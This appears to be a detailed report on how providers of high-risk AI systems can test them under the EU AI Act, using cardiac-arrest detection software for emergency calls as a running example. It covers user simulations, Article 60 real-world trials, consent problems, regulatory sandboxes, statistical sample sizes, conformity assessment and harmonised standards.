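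These results depend heavily on the adjustment. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of about 8%, and radiologists using AI recalled more women, not fewer. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists used the AI more often for examinations that it had tagged as normal. The researchers also checked their method with a placebo analysis, which found almost no effect where there should have been none. But adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have identified, whereas randomisation also balances unknown ones. Most of the additional cancers were early cancers confined to the milk ducts, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate* notes that follow-up was still needed to determine the effect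 on interval cancers.

PRAIM also shows that a tool can help despite many false alerts. When a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a warning appeared and marked the area. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. About one in five accepted warnings was therefore correct, roughly the same proportion as in Copenhagen. But a radiologist can check a warning by looking at the marked area again, while a dispatcher has to question a distressed caller without knowing what set off the alert. In MASAI, some of the benefit did not depend on radiologists accepting the AI's assessment, because the AI saved work by changing how many people read each image.

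### Over-reliance

Automation bias, or over-reliance, can lead a person to act on a wrong alert or to overlook a problem that the system did not flag. The Copenhagen trial could not measure the second effect because it excluded calls without an alert, which accounted for about 15% of cardiac arrests.

The PRAIM mammography study contains a hint that seeing an AI's assessment may change how radiologists read images. The AI tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. Radiologists who could see the tag spent a median of 16 seconds on these images, compared with 30 seconds on images without a tag or warning. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists in the comparison group, who could not see the tag the AI had computed, found 0.23 per 1,000.

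Over-reliance would produce this pattern, but the comparison rests on only 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so they may have used it less for images that already worried them. Even if over-reliance caused the whole difference, it would account for about 16 missed cancers, compared with 204 found after radiologists accepted the AI's warnings. The second radiologist might have caught some of those 204 anyway.

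Developers are often advised to have a system explain its output, to reduce both distrust and over-reliance. The emergency-call software, for example, could highlight the caller's words that raised the score, so that dispatchers could dismiss an alert based on a misheard phrase. But Amann and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made users no more likely to follow a model and less likely to notice its errors, perhaps because they had too much to read. A company should therefore test whether an explanation helps, as it would with any other feature.

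### Testing with users before sale

A provider can look for these effects before it sells the system. The cheapest method is a simulation in which working dispatchers handle calls from actors, with and without the software. The actors should follow scripts drawn from real calls, and the dispatchers should use their normal screens and have other tasks to do.

The choice of calls matters as much as the setting. Ordinary arrests with correct alerts would show only whether dispatchers notice the display. The company also needs:

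- false alerts in a realistic proportion, so that ten correct alerts come with about forty false ones if four in five are false in use
- arrests on which the software raises no alert, to see whether dispatchers relax
- late alerts, poor phone lines and callers who misreport breathing
- a failure of the software in the middle of a shift.

To show that recognition rises from 75% to 85%, with a 5% two-sided error rate and 80% power, the company would need about 250 arrest calls with the software and 250 without. This assumes that the results of the calls are independent, but results from the same dispatcher are correlated because some dispatchers are better than others. If each dispatcher handles *k* arrest calls and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the company must multiply the number of calls by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*. With ten arrest calls each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor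 is 1.45, so the company needs about 360 arrest calls, or 36 dispatchers, in each condition. Having the same dispatchers work with and without the software, on different calls in random order, removes much of this variation and reduces the number of calls needed.

A Copenhagen dispatcher handles 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year, so a realistic day in the simulator would usually contain none. The company has to include far more, and dispatchers who have just heard three will expect a fourth. The recognition rates will therefore probably be too high, even with a larger sample, although the comparison with and without the software is still informative. A one-day simulation also won't show whether dispatchers' trust in the software grows or fades over months.

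In a silent trial, the software runs on live calls but nobody sees its output. This can reveal technical problems. For example, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that Google's system needed a new operating threshold at British screening sites. A silent trial cannot show how users react to the output. To learn this, the company needs a trial with visible alerts, which must meet the legal conditions for real-world testing if it uses real calls.

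User testing is most useful when it happens early enough to change the product. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, first used fixed rules to remind clinicians how to treat common conditions, but the rules could not cover the variety of cases. It then tried an assistant built on a large language model. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the assistant brought some improvements in care, but Penda still had to make it intervene at key decisions without causing alert fatigue, and to work with clinicians so that they would use it. Penda redesigned the tool before the study that the paper reports.

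### What Article 14 implies for the test

Article 14 does not mention user testing. Besides a design that allows oversight, it requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do certain things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A provider can turn each of these into a task for the simulation:

| What Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable | Possible test with dispatchers |
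|---|---|
| Understanding the system's capacities and limits | After reading the instructions, can they explain what the absence of an alert means? |
| Remaining aware of automation bias | Do they recognise as many unflagged arrests with the software as without it? |
| Interpreting the output correctly | Do they treat an alert as a suspicion to check or as a diagnosis? |
| Disregarding or overriding the output | Do they reject false alerts, and how long does it take them? |
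| Stopping the system safely | Can they switch it off during a call and carry on? |

The wording on automation bias is weak because it concerns awareness rather than behaviour. Article 9 nevertheless makes it harder for a provider to argue that a warning in the manual is enough, because it requires the provider to reduce risks while considering the user's likely knowledge and training and the context of use. If dispatchers in a simulation read the warning and still miss more arrests that the system did not flag, the provider knows of a risk that the warning has not reduced.

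Article 14 requires that the overseer can disregard the output, so a provider could not lawfully raise *a* to 100% by making the software send an ambulance after every alert, with no way for the dispatcher to intervene. The provider has to raise *a* through fewer false alerts, a better display or better training instead.

The provider only partly controls training, since Article 26 makes deployers responsible for assigning oversight to competent, trained people. If dispatchers in the simulation had two days of training and a customer gives its staff one hour, the customer should not expect the same result. The provider should therefore test with the amount of training that customers can realistically give, and specify that amount in the instructions for use.

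<!-- Note to the editor: the Bean et al. study is not covered. The researcher was barred from the paper and from looking for it elsewhere, and left it to you whether the Nature Asia notice may be used. The pages also lacked the Penda study's results and the detailed findings of Beede et al., so neither is given here. -->

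## Testing in real-world conditions before a system is sold

Dispatchers in a simulator know that the callers are actors, so the company has to test the software on live calls to find out how they use it in ordinary work. Under Article 9(7), a provider's tests "may include" testing in real-world conditions, so the company can proceed to the conformity assessment after using only recordings and simulations, although it will then know less about how dispatchers respond to the alerts.

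### The definition, element by element

Article 3(57), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* reproduces in full, has five elements.

| Element | What it means for the emergency-call software |
|---|---|
| The test is temporary | The trial has an end date, after which the centre stops using the software |
| It concerns the system's intended purpose | Dispatchers use the software to recognise cardiac arrests, not to rate how satisfied callers are |
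| It takes place outside a laboratory or simulation | The callers are members of the public |
| It aims to gather "reliable and robust data" and to verify conformity with the Act | The company measures something relevant to Articles 8 to 15, so a sales demonstration does not qualify |
| It does not count as marketing if it meets all the conditions in Article 57 or 60 | The centre can use the software before the conformity assessment |

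This exception gives the company a strong reason to follow the rules, because without it the company would need a conformity assessment before the trial. The exception depends on meeting "all the conditions", so a company that breaches one of them has, on a literal reading, put an unassessed high-risk system into service. An authority may treat a small lapse more leniently, since Article 76 also allows it to order changes to the trial.

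Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the requirements that a trial would verify do not apply to the emergency-call software until December 2027. The classification rules also start then, so it is unclear whether Article 60 binds anyone before that date. Until then, the company could sell the software without a trial, so it has little reason to accept the conditions below.

### What Article 60 requires

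Article 60 is meant to speed up the development of high-risk AI systems by allowing them to be tested in real-world conditions, according to *Recital 141* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It includes safeguards because these tests can affect individuals.

The company must first write a real-world testing plan and submit it to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) in the country where it will run the trial. Article 3(53) defines the plan as a document that describes the test's objectives, methodology, monitoring, organisation and conduct, and the places, population and period it covers. Article 60(1) requires the Commission to specify the plan's detailed elements in an implementing act, but sets no deadline. Without such an act, the company has only the definition to follow. It should in any case include its metrics, acceptance thresholds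 and method of analysis in the plan, so that the authority has dated proof that the company chose them before it saw any results.

If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan and the trial as approved. Where national law does not provide for tacit approval, the company must wait for an authorisation. An earlier draft allowed 45 days, according to the Council of the EU (2023). Tacit approval is a weak check, since nobody may have read the plan, and it does not replace any ethical review that EU or national law requires.

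The company must then register the trial in an EU database. Springlex's *Annex IX* (2024) lists the required details: an identification number, contact details for the provider and deployers, a brief description of the system, a summary of the plan, and any suspension or termination. The list does not include results. Under Article 71(4), only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see the entry, unless the provider agrees to make it public. The company must notify the authority of the final outcomes, but a dispatch centre considering buying the software may never learn that an earlier trial went badly. Separate, more restricted registration rules apply to law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure.

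A trial may last only as long as it needs to, and no more than six months. The company can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The extension needs no new approval, but it can distort the result. For example, suppose software with a sensitivity of exactly 85% has a 5% chance of passing a test for "more than 85%" after six months. If the company extends the trial only when the software fails, and then repeats the test on all the data, the overall chance of passing rises to about 8%. The plan should therefore state when the company will analyse the data and what would justify an extension.

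Osborne Clarke's consolidated text contains several further conditions:

- The company must have an establishment or a legal representative in the EU.
- It must give the dispatch centre the instructions for use and any other information relevant to the centre's decision to take part, and the two must sign an agreement on their roles.
- Suitably qualified people with enough training and authority must oversee the trial, both at the company and at the centre.
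- People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection.
- The company may send trial data outside the EU only with the safeguards that EU law prescribes.
- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's output effectively.

An alert easily meets the last condition because the dispatcher can ignore it. A recruitment system may not meet it, because the employer can reverse a rejection made in the trial only while the job is still open.

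The authority can inspect the trial without warning and can order the company to change, suspend or end it. The company must report any serious incident and reduce the risk at once. If it cannot reduce the risk, it must suspend the trial until it can, or end the trial and recall the software. Most people who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital die however well the dispatcher performs, so the plan should set out how reviewers will decide whether the software contributed to a death. The company is liable under EU and national law for any damage it causes in the trial.

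### Whose consent the company needs

Article 60 requires the informed consent of the trial's "subjects". Under Article 61, they must consent freely before they take part, after receiving clear information about the trial's aims, conditions and duration and about their rights. The company must date and document the consent and give the subjects a copy. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any detriment, and can ask the company to delete their personal data. According to the AI Act Service Desk page, this consent is separate from consent under data protection law, so one does not count as the other.

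These rules are very difficult to meet when testing the emergency-call software. A person reporting a collapse cannot stop to read an information sheet, and an unconscious patient cannot consent. The exception for cases where seeking consent would make the test impossible covers only law enforcement. If callers and patients are subjects, a trial with visible alerts seems close to impossible under Article 60. The Copenhagen trial, which randomised alerts on 5,242 emergency calls, would then have needed documented consent before each call.

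The Act defines a subject as a natural person who "participates" in the test. The company could argue that only the dispatchers participate, since they are the ones who work with the software. Article 60a gives this some support because it applies the same consent condition to trials of products such as cars, and lawmakers can hardly have expected a car company to get every pedestrian's signature.

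But other provisions suggest that the subjects include the people about whom the system makes predictions. Article 61 requires the company to tell subjects how they can ask for a prediction or decision to be reversed or disregarded, which is more useful to a patient or a job applicant than to a dispatcher, who can ignore the alert anyway. The special protection based on age and disability also fits patients better than staff. The broader reading therefore looks stronger, and the company should raise the question with the authority before it makes a live trial central to its evidence. A plan that openly describes how the company will handle consent, and that the authority has expressly approved, would be safer than one that counts as approved because the authority did not reply.

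Consent is easier to seek in recruitment, because an employer can ask applicants for it on the application form. Applicants who refuse must still have the same chance of getting the job, and some may doubt that they will.

### What changed in 2026

Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III. An amendment extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. According to recital 26 of the amendment, the aim is to foster innovation, subject to sufficient safeguards. Other laws on testing these products still apply, so a company with software that finds tumours in scans must also follow the rules on clinical investigations in medical device law.

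Since the extension, Article 60(4)(c) has required providers of Section A products to register their trials, but the amendment did not change Article 71 or Annex IX, which still refer only to Annex III systems.

The new Article 60a lets each Member State decide whether to allow real-world testing of Section B products, which include cars, aircraft and now machinery. A Council of the EU document on the proposed amendment lists the car industry among those that would benefit from wider real-world testing. A state that wants to allow it must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before putting the framework into effect. The provider and the authority must agree on a testing plan, and the authority's silence does not count as approval.

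The framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, but from Article 60(4) it need include only points (d) to (j). This leaves out point (k), which requires that the system's output can be reversed and disregarded. No recital explains this omission. The most likely reason is that some of a car's actions, such as an emergency stop that causes a collision, cannot be reversed. That would justify dropping only the word "reversed", because a safety driver can still override many of a car's decisions. A Member State can still require an override. Its framework must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, which would be hard to do for cars without an override.

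Trials under Article 60a verify conformity with Articles 8 to 15, even though those articles do not apply directly to Section B products. Recital 27 explains that the laws for each sector will eventually contain corresponding requirements. A manufacturer can therefore start testing against the text on which its own rules will draw. For machinery, the Commission must adopt those requirements in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

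Two points remain unclear. Article 3(57) still exempts a trial from counting as marketing only if it meets Article 57 or 60, and does not mention Article 60a. This may matter little, because most of the Act's marketing rules do not apply to Section B products. Article 60a(6) is a bigger practical problem. It requires trials to comply with the sector's own legislation, but adds that this legislation must not affect Article 60a to the extent necessary to enable the testing. A car company could read the second part as permission to test on public roads despite a rule against it, while a road authority could cite the first part to stop the test.

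### Testing inside a regulatory sandbox

The company could instead apply to join an AI regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme in which an authority helps providers develop and test new systems before putting them on the market. The 2026 amendment gives each Member State until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox in operation, a year later than the original deadline. It also allows the Commission's AI Office to set up a sandbox for systems the Office supervises, including many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

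| | Trial under Article 60 | Trial in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The authority approves the plan, or does not answer for 30 days where national law allows tacit approval | The company meets the selection criteria and agrees on a plan with the authority |
| Longest duration | Six months plus six | The authority can allow more |
| Help from the authority | None required | Guidance on what the Act requires and how to comply |
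| Document at the end | None from the authority | An exit report and, on request, written proof of what the company did |
| Fines under the Act | Possible | None, if the company keeps to the plan and terms and follows guidance in good faith |
| Liability for damage | Yes | Yes |

The exit report describes the activities, results and lessons learnt. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take it "positively into account", although it is not a certificate. The protection from fines can extend to other laws if the authorities responsible for those laws took part in the supervision and gave guidance. The protection does not cover claims by a patient's family.

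Article 76(2) also lets the authority waive two of the conditions in Article 60 for trials in a sandbox: the time limit and the protection of vulnerable people. The second waiver is surprising, but Article 58(4) requires the authority to agree on appropriate safeguards with the company, and these could protect vulnerable people instead. Article 76(2) does not let the authority waive consent, so a sandbox does not clearly solve the problem with emergency calls.

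A regulatory sandbox may help a provider test a system on recordings. Article 59 allows a provider in a sandbox to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if the system serves a substantial public interest in an area such as public health and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. A dispatch centre's archive of old calls could qualify. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned, so this permission suits a test on recordings but cannot be used for live alerts.

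A small company with an unusual system may find a sandbox worth applying to for the guidance alone. Small and medium-sized companies have priority and generally pay nothing. A large provider with a simple plan may prefer to test under Article 60, because a sandbox authority can take three months to decide whether to admit it.

### What six months of calls can show

The centre in the earlier example, with about 1,000 cardiac arrests a year, will handle about 500 in six months. If the software flags 85% of them, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/500), or about 3 percentage points either way. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of arrests, doubling the length of the trial would reduce it by only about 30%.

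| Arrests | Where they might come from | Margin around 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One group of callers at this centre in six months | ±9.9 points |
| 100 | The same group in twelve months, or a centre one-fifth the size in six | ±7.0 points |
| 500 | The whole centre in six months | ±3.1 points |
| 1,000 | The whole centre in twelve months | ±2.2 points |

A group with only 50 arrests could have a true sensitivity of 75% or 95%, so the trial could easily miss a 15-point gap between this group and everyone else. To find smaller gaps within the time limit, the company has to run the trial at several centres at once or add recorded calls from the group.

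The margin covers only chance. Consent can introduce a further error that more calls will not reduce. In the earlier example, System A caught 91% of the arrests that native speakers reported and 60% of the others, or 85% overall. Suppose consent were possible, and 60% of native speakers gave it but only 30% of other callers did. The share of arrests reported by non-native speakers would fall from 20% to 11%, and the measured sensitivity would rise from 85% to 88% solely because of who agreed to take part.

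The company can correct this error by weighting each group by its share of all calls, but this does not remove errors caused by differences it has not recorded. For example, people who agree may be calmer or speak more clearly, so the software may recognize their speech more accurately.

Withdrawals can have the same effect. If the software misses 75 of 500 arrests and the families of 15 of the missed patients have their data deleted, its measured sensitivity rises from 85% to 87.6% (425 of 485). Withdrawal does not affect activities already carried out, so the company should calculate its results promptly and report how many people withdrew.

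### Silent, before-and-after and randomised trials

The design of the trial determines whether the company measures only what the software detects or also what dispatchers do with its alerts.

| Design | What the company compares | What it can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The software's hidden output with the dispatchers' own decisions on the same calls | Sensitivity, false alerts and technical faults in working conditions | It shows nothing about how dispatchers respond |
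| Before-and-after | A period without alerts and a later period with them | Whether recognition improved | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Randomised | Calls, shifts or centres that chance assigns to have alerts or not | Whether the alerts caused the improvement | It needs many arrests, and dispatchers may carry habits from one group to the other |

A silent trial uses the 500 arrests efficiently because it tests both the software and the dispatchers on every one. If dispatchers miss 125, the company can estimate, to within about nine percentage points, what share of those the software would have flagged. That share sets an upper limit on how many more arrests the alerts could help dispatchers recognise. If it is very low, a trial with visible alerts is not worth running.

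For a before-and-after trial, the company could leave the alerts off for three months and turn them on for the next three. Each period would contain about 250 arrests, enough by the earlier calculation to detect an improvement from 75% to 85%. But the first period might fall in winter and the second in spring, or the centre might introduce a new dispatcher script in between, and either could affect recognition. The training that comes with the software could also improve recognition, even if dispatchers ignored the alerts.

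Figures from Copenhagen suggest how large such an error can be. Dispatchers recognised 72.5% of cardiac arrests in the 2014 recordings and 77.5% on live calls during the 2018–2019 trial. A simple comparison of the two periods would have attributed the whole five-point rise to the software. In the randomised comparison, the alerts raised recognition by 2.6 points, but dispatchers saw them on fewer than half of all arrests, so the alerts account for only about one point of the rise. A comparison centre without the software would make a before-and-after trial more convincing, since a national campaign or a hard winter would affect both centres.

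Randomisation deals with these problems best, but the company still has to choose what to randomise. If it randomises individual calls, as in Copenhagen, what dispatchers learn from the alerts can carry over to calls without them. Randomising whole shifts means dispatchers switch less often between working with and without alerts. It also loses little precision, because a centre with 500 arrests in six months averages fewer than one per eight-hour shift. Randomising centres prevents dispatchers from carrying over what they learn, but it loses much more precision. If each centre has 250 arrests and the correlation between results at the same centre is only 0.01, the formula from the previous section makes each centre's arrests equivalent to 72 independent ones.

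The time limit restricts all of these designs. Detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% would require about 1,100 arrests in each group, or more than two years at this centre. Under Article 60, the company would need three such centres for the full twelve months. The Copenhagen trial lasted sixteen months, which only a sandbox would allow. Showing that survival rose from 10% to 12% would take longer still, because the company would need about 3,800 arrests in each group.

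The company could sensibly start with a silent trial, fix any problems it finds, and then randomise visible alerts. If it changes the software between the two phases, it should not count the silent trial towards the final result.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

It is uncertain whether a silent trial counts as a real-world test. It takes place outside a laboratory and can produce reliable data on whether the system meets the Act's requirements. But the software's intended purpose is to help dispatchers, which it does not do in a silent trial. Hidden output also has no consequences for the patient, which weakens the case for applying the safeguards. If a silent trial is not a real-world test, Article 2(8) excludes it from the Act, and the company has to comply only with other law, mainly data protection law. If an authority disagreed, the company would need consent that callers cannot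 give.

The company can largely avoid the question by running the software on the previous day's recordings. This would be an ordinary test on recorded data and would give nearly the same estimates of sensitivity and false alerts. It would not show whether the servers can keep up with live calls, which was a problem in Copenhagen.

Suppose a recruitment company offers a free public beta of its CV-scoring system to any employer who signs up on its website. The company has placed the system on the market, because free supply counts too. Calling it a "beta version" or warning that the software is still experimental would not change this. To run a real-world test instead, the company would have to choose which employers take part, set an end date and satisfy Article 60.

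Trying a new version on existing customers is harder to classify, because Article 60 covers only testing before a system goes on the market, and an earlier version is already on sale. The classification should depend on how much the new version changes. If the emergency-call company extends its software to strokes, that is a substantial modification, and it seems reasonable to treat the new version as not yet on the market so that the company can test it under Article 60 first. If the company only adjusts the colour of the alert, it can release the change and monitor the result. Switching half of its customers to a substantially different version and calling this routine monitoring would be risky, because those centres would be using a system that nobody has assessed.

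London's police trials show how a test can turn into ordinary use. Between 2016 and 2019 the Metropolitan Police carried out ten "test deployments" of live facial recognition. Fussey and Murray, of the University of Essex, observed the last six for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They assessed 42 matches and could confirm only 8 as correct. They also criticised the police for mixing a trial with an operation, since officers used a technology they were still testing to stop and arrest people. Passers-by had no real opportunity to refuse, because officers could treat avoiding the cameras as suspicious.

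Article 60 would be an obstacle to the same trial in the EU. It lets police test a system without the subjects' consent only if asking for consent would prevent the test. This exception was a response to the concern, which the Council of the EU recorded during the negotiations, that police might be unable to obtain consent beforehand. When police use it, they must delete the subjects' personal data after the test, and neither the test nor its outcome may negatively affect the subjects. Stopping someone because of a false match, or arresting someone because of a correct one, is plainly a negative effect. Article 5 would be a further obstacle, because it prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few narrow purposes, and Article 60 leaves that prohibition intact.

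An EU police force that wanted to rely on the exception would therefore have to separate the test from its operations. It could put consenting volunteers on the watchlist, much as the National Physical Laboratory did in its later study, and have them walk through a crowd while officers ignore alerts about anyone else. If Article 5 allowed it, the trial would measure how often the software misses volunteers and wrongly matches passers-by, but it would not show how officers decide whom to stop.

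## What a conformity assessment establishes

After the emergency-call company finishes its tests, with or without a trial on live calls, it needs a conformity assessment before it can sell the software. Article 3(20) defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The company carries out the assessment of this software itself, and no outsider has to see the test results before the first dispatch centre starts using the software.

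### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 assigns a procedure to each kind of high-risk system. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the routes are as follows.

| System | Procedure | Who judges it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as emergency calls, recruitment and credit scoring | Internal control under Annex VI | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
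| Biometrics in all other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The product's own procedure, extended to Articles 8 to 15 | Usually a notified body |

Point 1 of Annex III covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or recognise their emotions. If the provider has applied only part of a relevant standard, it needs a notified body. It may choose any notified body unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for an EU institution, in which case the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For police systems, that authority is the data protection authority or a similarly independent body, which will later have to supervise a system it approved.

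For Section A products, the assessment under the product's own law must also cover the provider's quality management system. Notified bodies that already work under those laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The 2026 amendment also makes clear that high-risk status does not remove a manufacturer's right under product law to choose a procedure without a third party. But if that right depends on applying harmonised standards to the product, the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of Articles 8 to 15.

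A system that falls under both Annex III and Section A follows the product's procedure. If the cardiac-arrest software were a medical device that needed outside assessment, a notified body would examine the same evidence that the company now judges alone, though the risk to patients would be the same.

Since the amendment, Article 75(1e) has made the AI Office responsible for third-party assessments of the systems it supervises. It supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must entrust the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the provider directly. Few systems will qualify. The first condition excludes systems related to Annex I products, and systems listed in points 2 to 8 of Annex III need no third-party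 assessment. That leaves mainly biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition system that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If the emergency-call company had developed a general-purpose model for its software, the AI Office would supervise the software, but the company would still assess it alone.

A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. Internal control produces no certificate and has no expiry date. A buyer can tell which procedure was used from the CE marking, which is followed by the notified body's identification number if a notified body took part in the assessment.

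Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can temporarily let a provider market a specific system in the authority's own country before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. The authority must first conclude that the system meets Articles 8 to 15. A new epidemic might justify this exception, but an ordinary shortage of dispatchers probably would not.

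### How test evidence passes through the file

All these routes depend on the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV lists. Point 2(g) requires the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data, the metrics, the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The natural reading of "all" is that if the company failed two tests and passed the third, all three reports belong in the file. As calculated earlier, inadequate software has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three fresh attempts, and a reader who sees only the successful report cannot allow for this.

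Besides the reasons for the metrics, the file must describe where the system performs poorly. Under internal control, the company then makes the three checks in Annex VI:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with the documentation.

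None of these checks requires a new test. The company uses its test results mainly in the second check, when it compares them with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Those articles set no numerical performance levels, so in practice the company compares its results with thresholds it set itself. Annex VI does not require a different person to make this comparison, so the engineer who signed the test report could also approve it. A careful company would assign the comparison to someone who did not build the software and earns no bonus from its launch.

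The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47 and keeps it available to authorities for ten years. Annex V requires the declaration to identify the system, list any harmonised standards used and give the signatory's name and function. The declaration must also state that the company has "sole responsibility" for issuing it.

Before marketing most Annex III systems, the provider must register them in an EU database and upload the declaration and the instructions for use. For the emergency-call software, this information is public. Since the instructions must include the declared accuracy, a dispatch centre can compare competing products before contacting the providers. Providers do not have to upload test reports, so the centre will not see how many attempts it took to reach the declared sensitivity of 88%.

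Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and where necessary it has full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can inspect the trained model, including its parameters, only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. Notified bodies that assess Section A products also have the powers to obtain data, demand tests and inspect the model.

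The National Physical Laboratory's test of Idemia's facial recognition algorithm included only 60 Black women, too few to rule out a substantial false-match rate. A notified body assessing similar software could ask the provider to test 299 Black women, enough to show a rate below 1% if none had a false match.

A notified body that finds a system non-compliant must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The provider cannot apply to two notified bodies at once, and notified bodies must tell each other which quality management approvals and documentation certificates they have refused. A company that fails its own internal control does not have to report the failure, since it can improve the software and repeat the checks.

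### What a real-world test contributes

A real-world test can supply evidence for a conformity assessment, but the Act does not require such a test, and neither Annex VI nor Annex VII mentions one. Even a successful test cannot replace the assessment, because it covers only part of what the Act requires. For example, a test of software that helps dispatchers detect cardiac arrests can show how many arrests it detects and whether dispatchers can override it, but not whether the training data were suitable or the technical documentation is complete.

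Approving a trial plan also does not mean approving the result. Under Article 57(7), the exit report from a sandbox counts in the provider's favour. No notified body assesses the emergency-call company's software, so the report would help the company mainly if an authority investigated the software later. Article 60 has no similar rule for trials outside a sandbox, so the weight of such a trial depends only on its design and results.

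Suppose the software detects 1,800 of 2,000 cardiac arrests (90%) in recordings. The company had set an acceptance threshold of more than 85%, with 95% confidence. The company then runs a six-month trial at one centre, with 500 arrests.

If the software catches 440 of them, its sensitivity is 88% and the lower confidence bound is just above 85%. The company can use this result to support its claim for that centre and others like it. Its report should state the software version, the operating threshold and how many calls it excluded for lack of consent. The instructions should give the 88% as well as the 90%, because deployers will use the software on live calls.

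If the software catches only 400, its sensitivity is 80% and the upper bound is about 83%, so chance is unlikely to explain why it missed the threshold. If the company combined the trial with the recordings, the software would pass comfortably, with 2,200 of 2,500 arrests caught, or 88%. But the combined figure would hide the software's failure in the only working dispatch centre where anyone has tried it.

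| Part of the file | After catching 440 of 500 | After catching 400 of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | The trial report, next to the one on recordings | The trial report, and a report on every later retest |
| Capabilities and limits | 88% at centres of this kind | 80% at this centre, with the cause if the company knows it |
| Risk management | Why the remaining missed arrests are acceptable | The new risk, the changes made and evidence that they worked |
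| Instructions for use | Both results and the conditions behind them | The conditions in which the software does worse or is unsuitable |

After the bad result, the company can repair the software and test it on new calls. If it finds that an old telephone system caused the errors, it can exclude centres with that system from the intended purpose. It may also argue that the trial was faulty, for example because some patients' hospital records were missing. That argument is credible only if the company would have made it after a good result too. Leaving the trial out of the file would be wrong. It would also be risky, because the company must send the final outcomes of an Article 60 trial to the market surveillance authority, and the authority could notice the gap.

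In Copenhagen, the software detected 85% of cardiac arrests on live calls, but the trial could not establish whether its alerts helped dispatchers recognise more of them. A company with a mixed result like this could declare the sensitivity, but it should record the effect on dispatchers as unproven and not advertise it. The company would still lack important evidence, because the software exists to help dispatchers.

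### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A provider that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cites the standard. Providers need not use standards, but those that don't must describe in the technical documentation how they met the requirements. An authority can still find that a system built to a standard breaks the Act, and Article 79 lists shortcomings in the standard itself among the possible causes of non-compliance.

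The European Commission first requested standards on AI in 2023 from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard supporting the Act on 30 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the two bodies adopted it on 12 July and that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It appears to be the only AI Act standard with that status so far. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and slow progress on national frameworks for conformity assessment have made compliance harder than expected.

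EN 18286 covers quality management under Article 17. The October 2025 draft, available in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on verification and validation, data management, changes to systems and post-market monitoring. It defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The standard can therefore help the company organise its tests, but it applies to every sector and does not specify what share of cardiac arrests the software should detect. It also does not help a biometrics provider avoid a notified body, because that choice depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15.

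The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is more relevant to testing. The version in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) dates from May 2026, when the standards bodies sent it to their national members for comment. A draft at that stage gives no presumption of conformity. It has a chapter on testing, with clauses on the test plan, real-world testing, and monitoring and reporting. Several of its definitions would affect the emergency-call company:

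- A test plan is a written document in the risk management file that describes the objectives of the tests and the means and schedule for achieving them. Annex IV does not expressly ask for one.
- Real-world testing can cover usability as well as technical performance, so a study of how dispatchers respond to alerts would fit.
- A test report "may contain statistical analysis", which leaves open whether it has to include a confidence interval.

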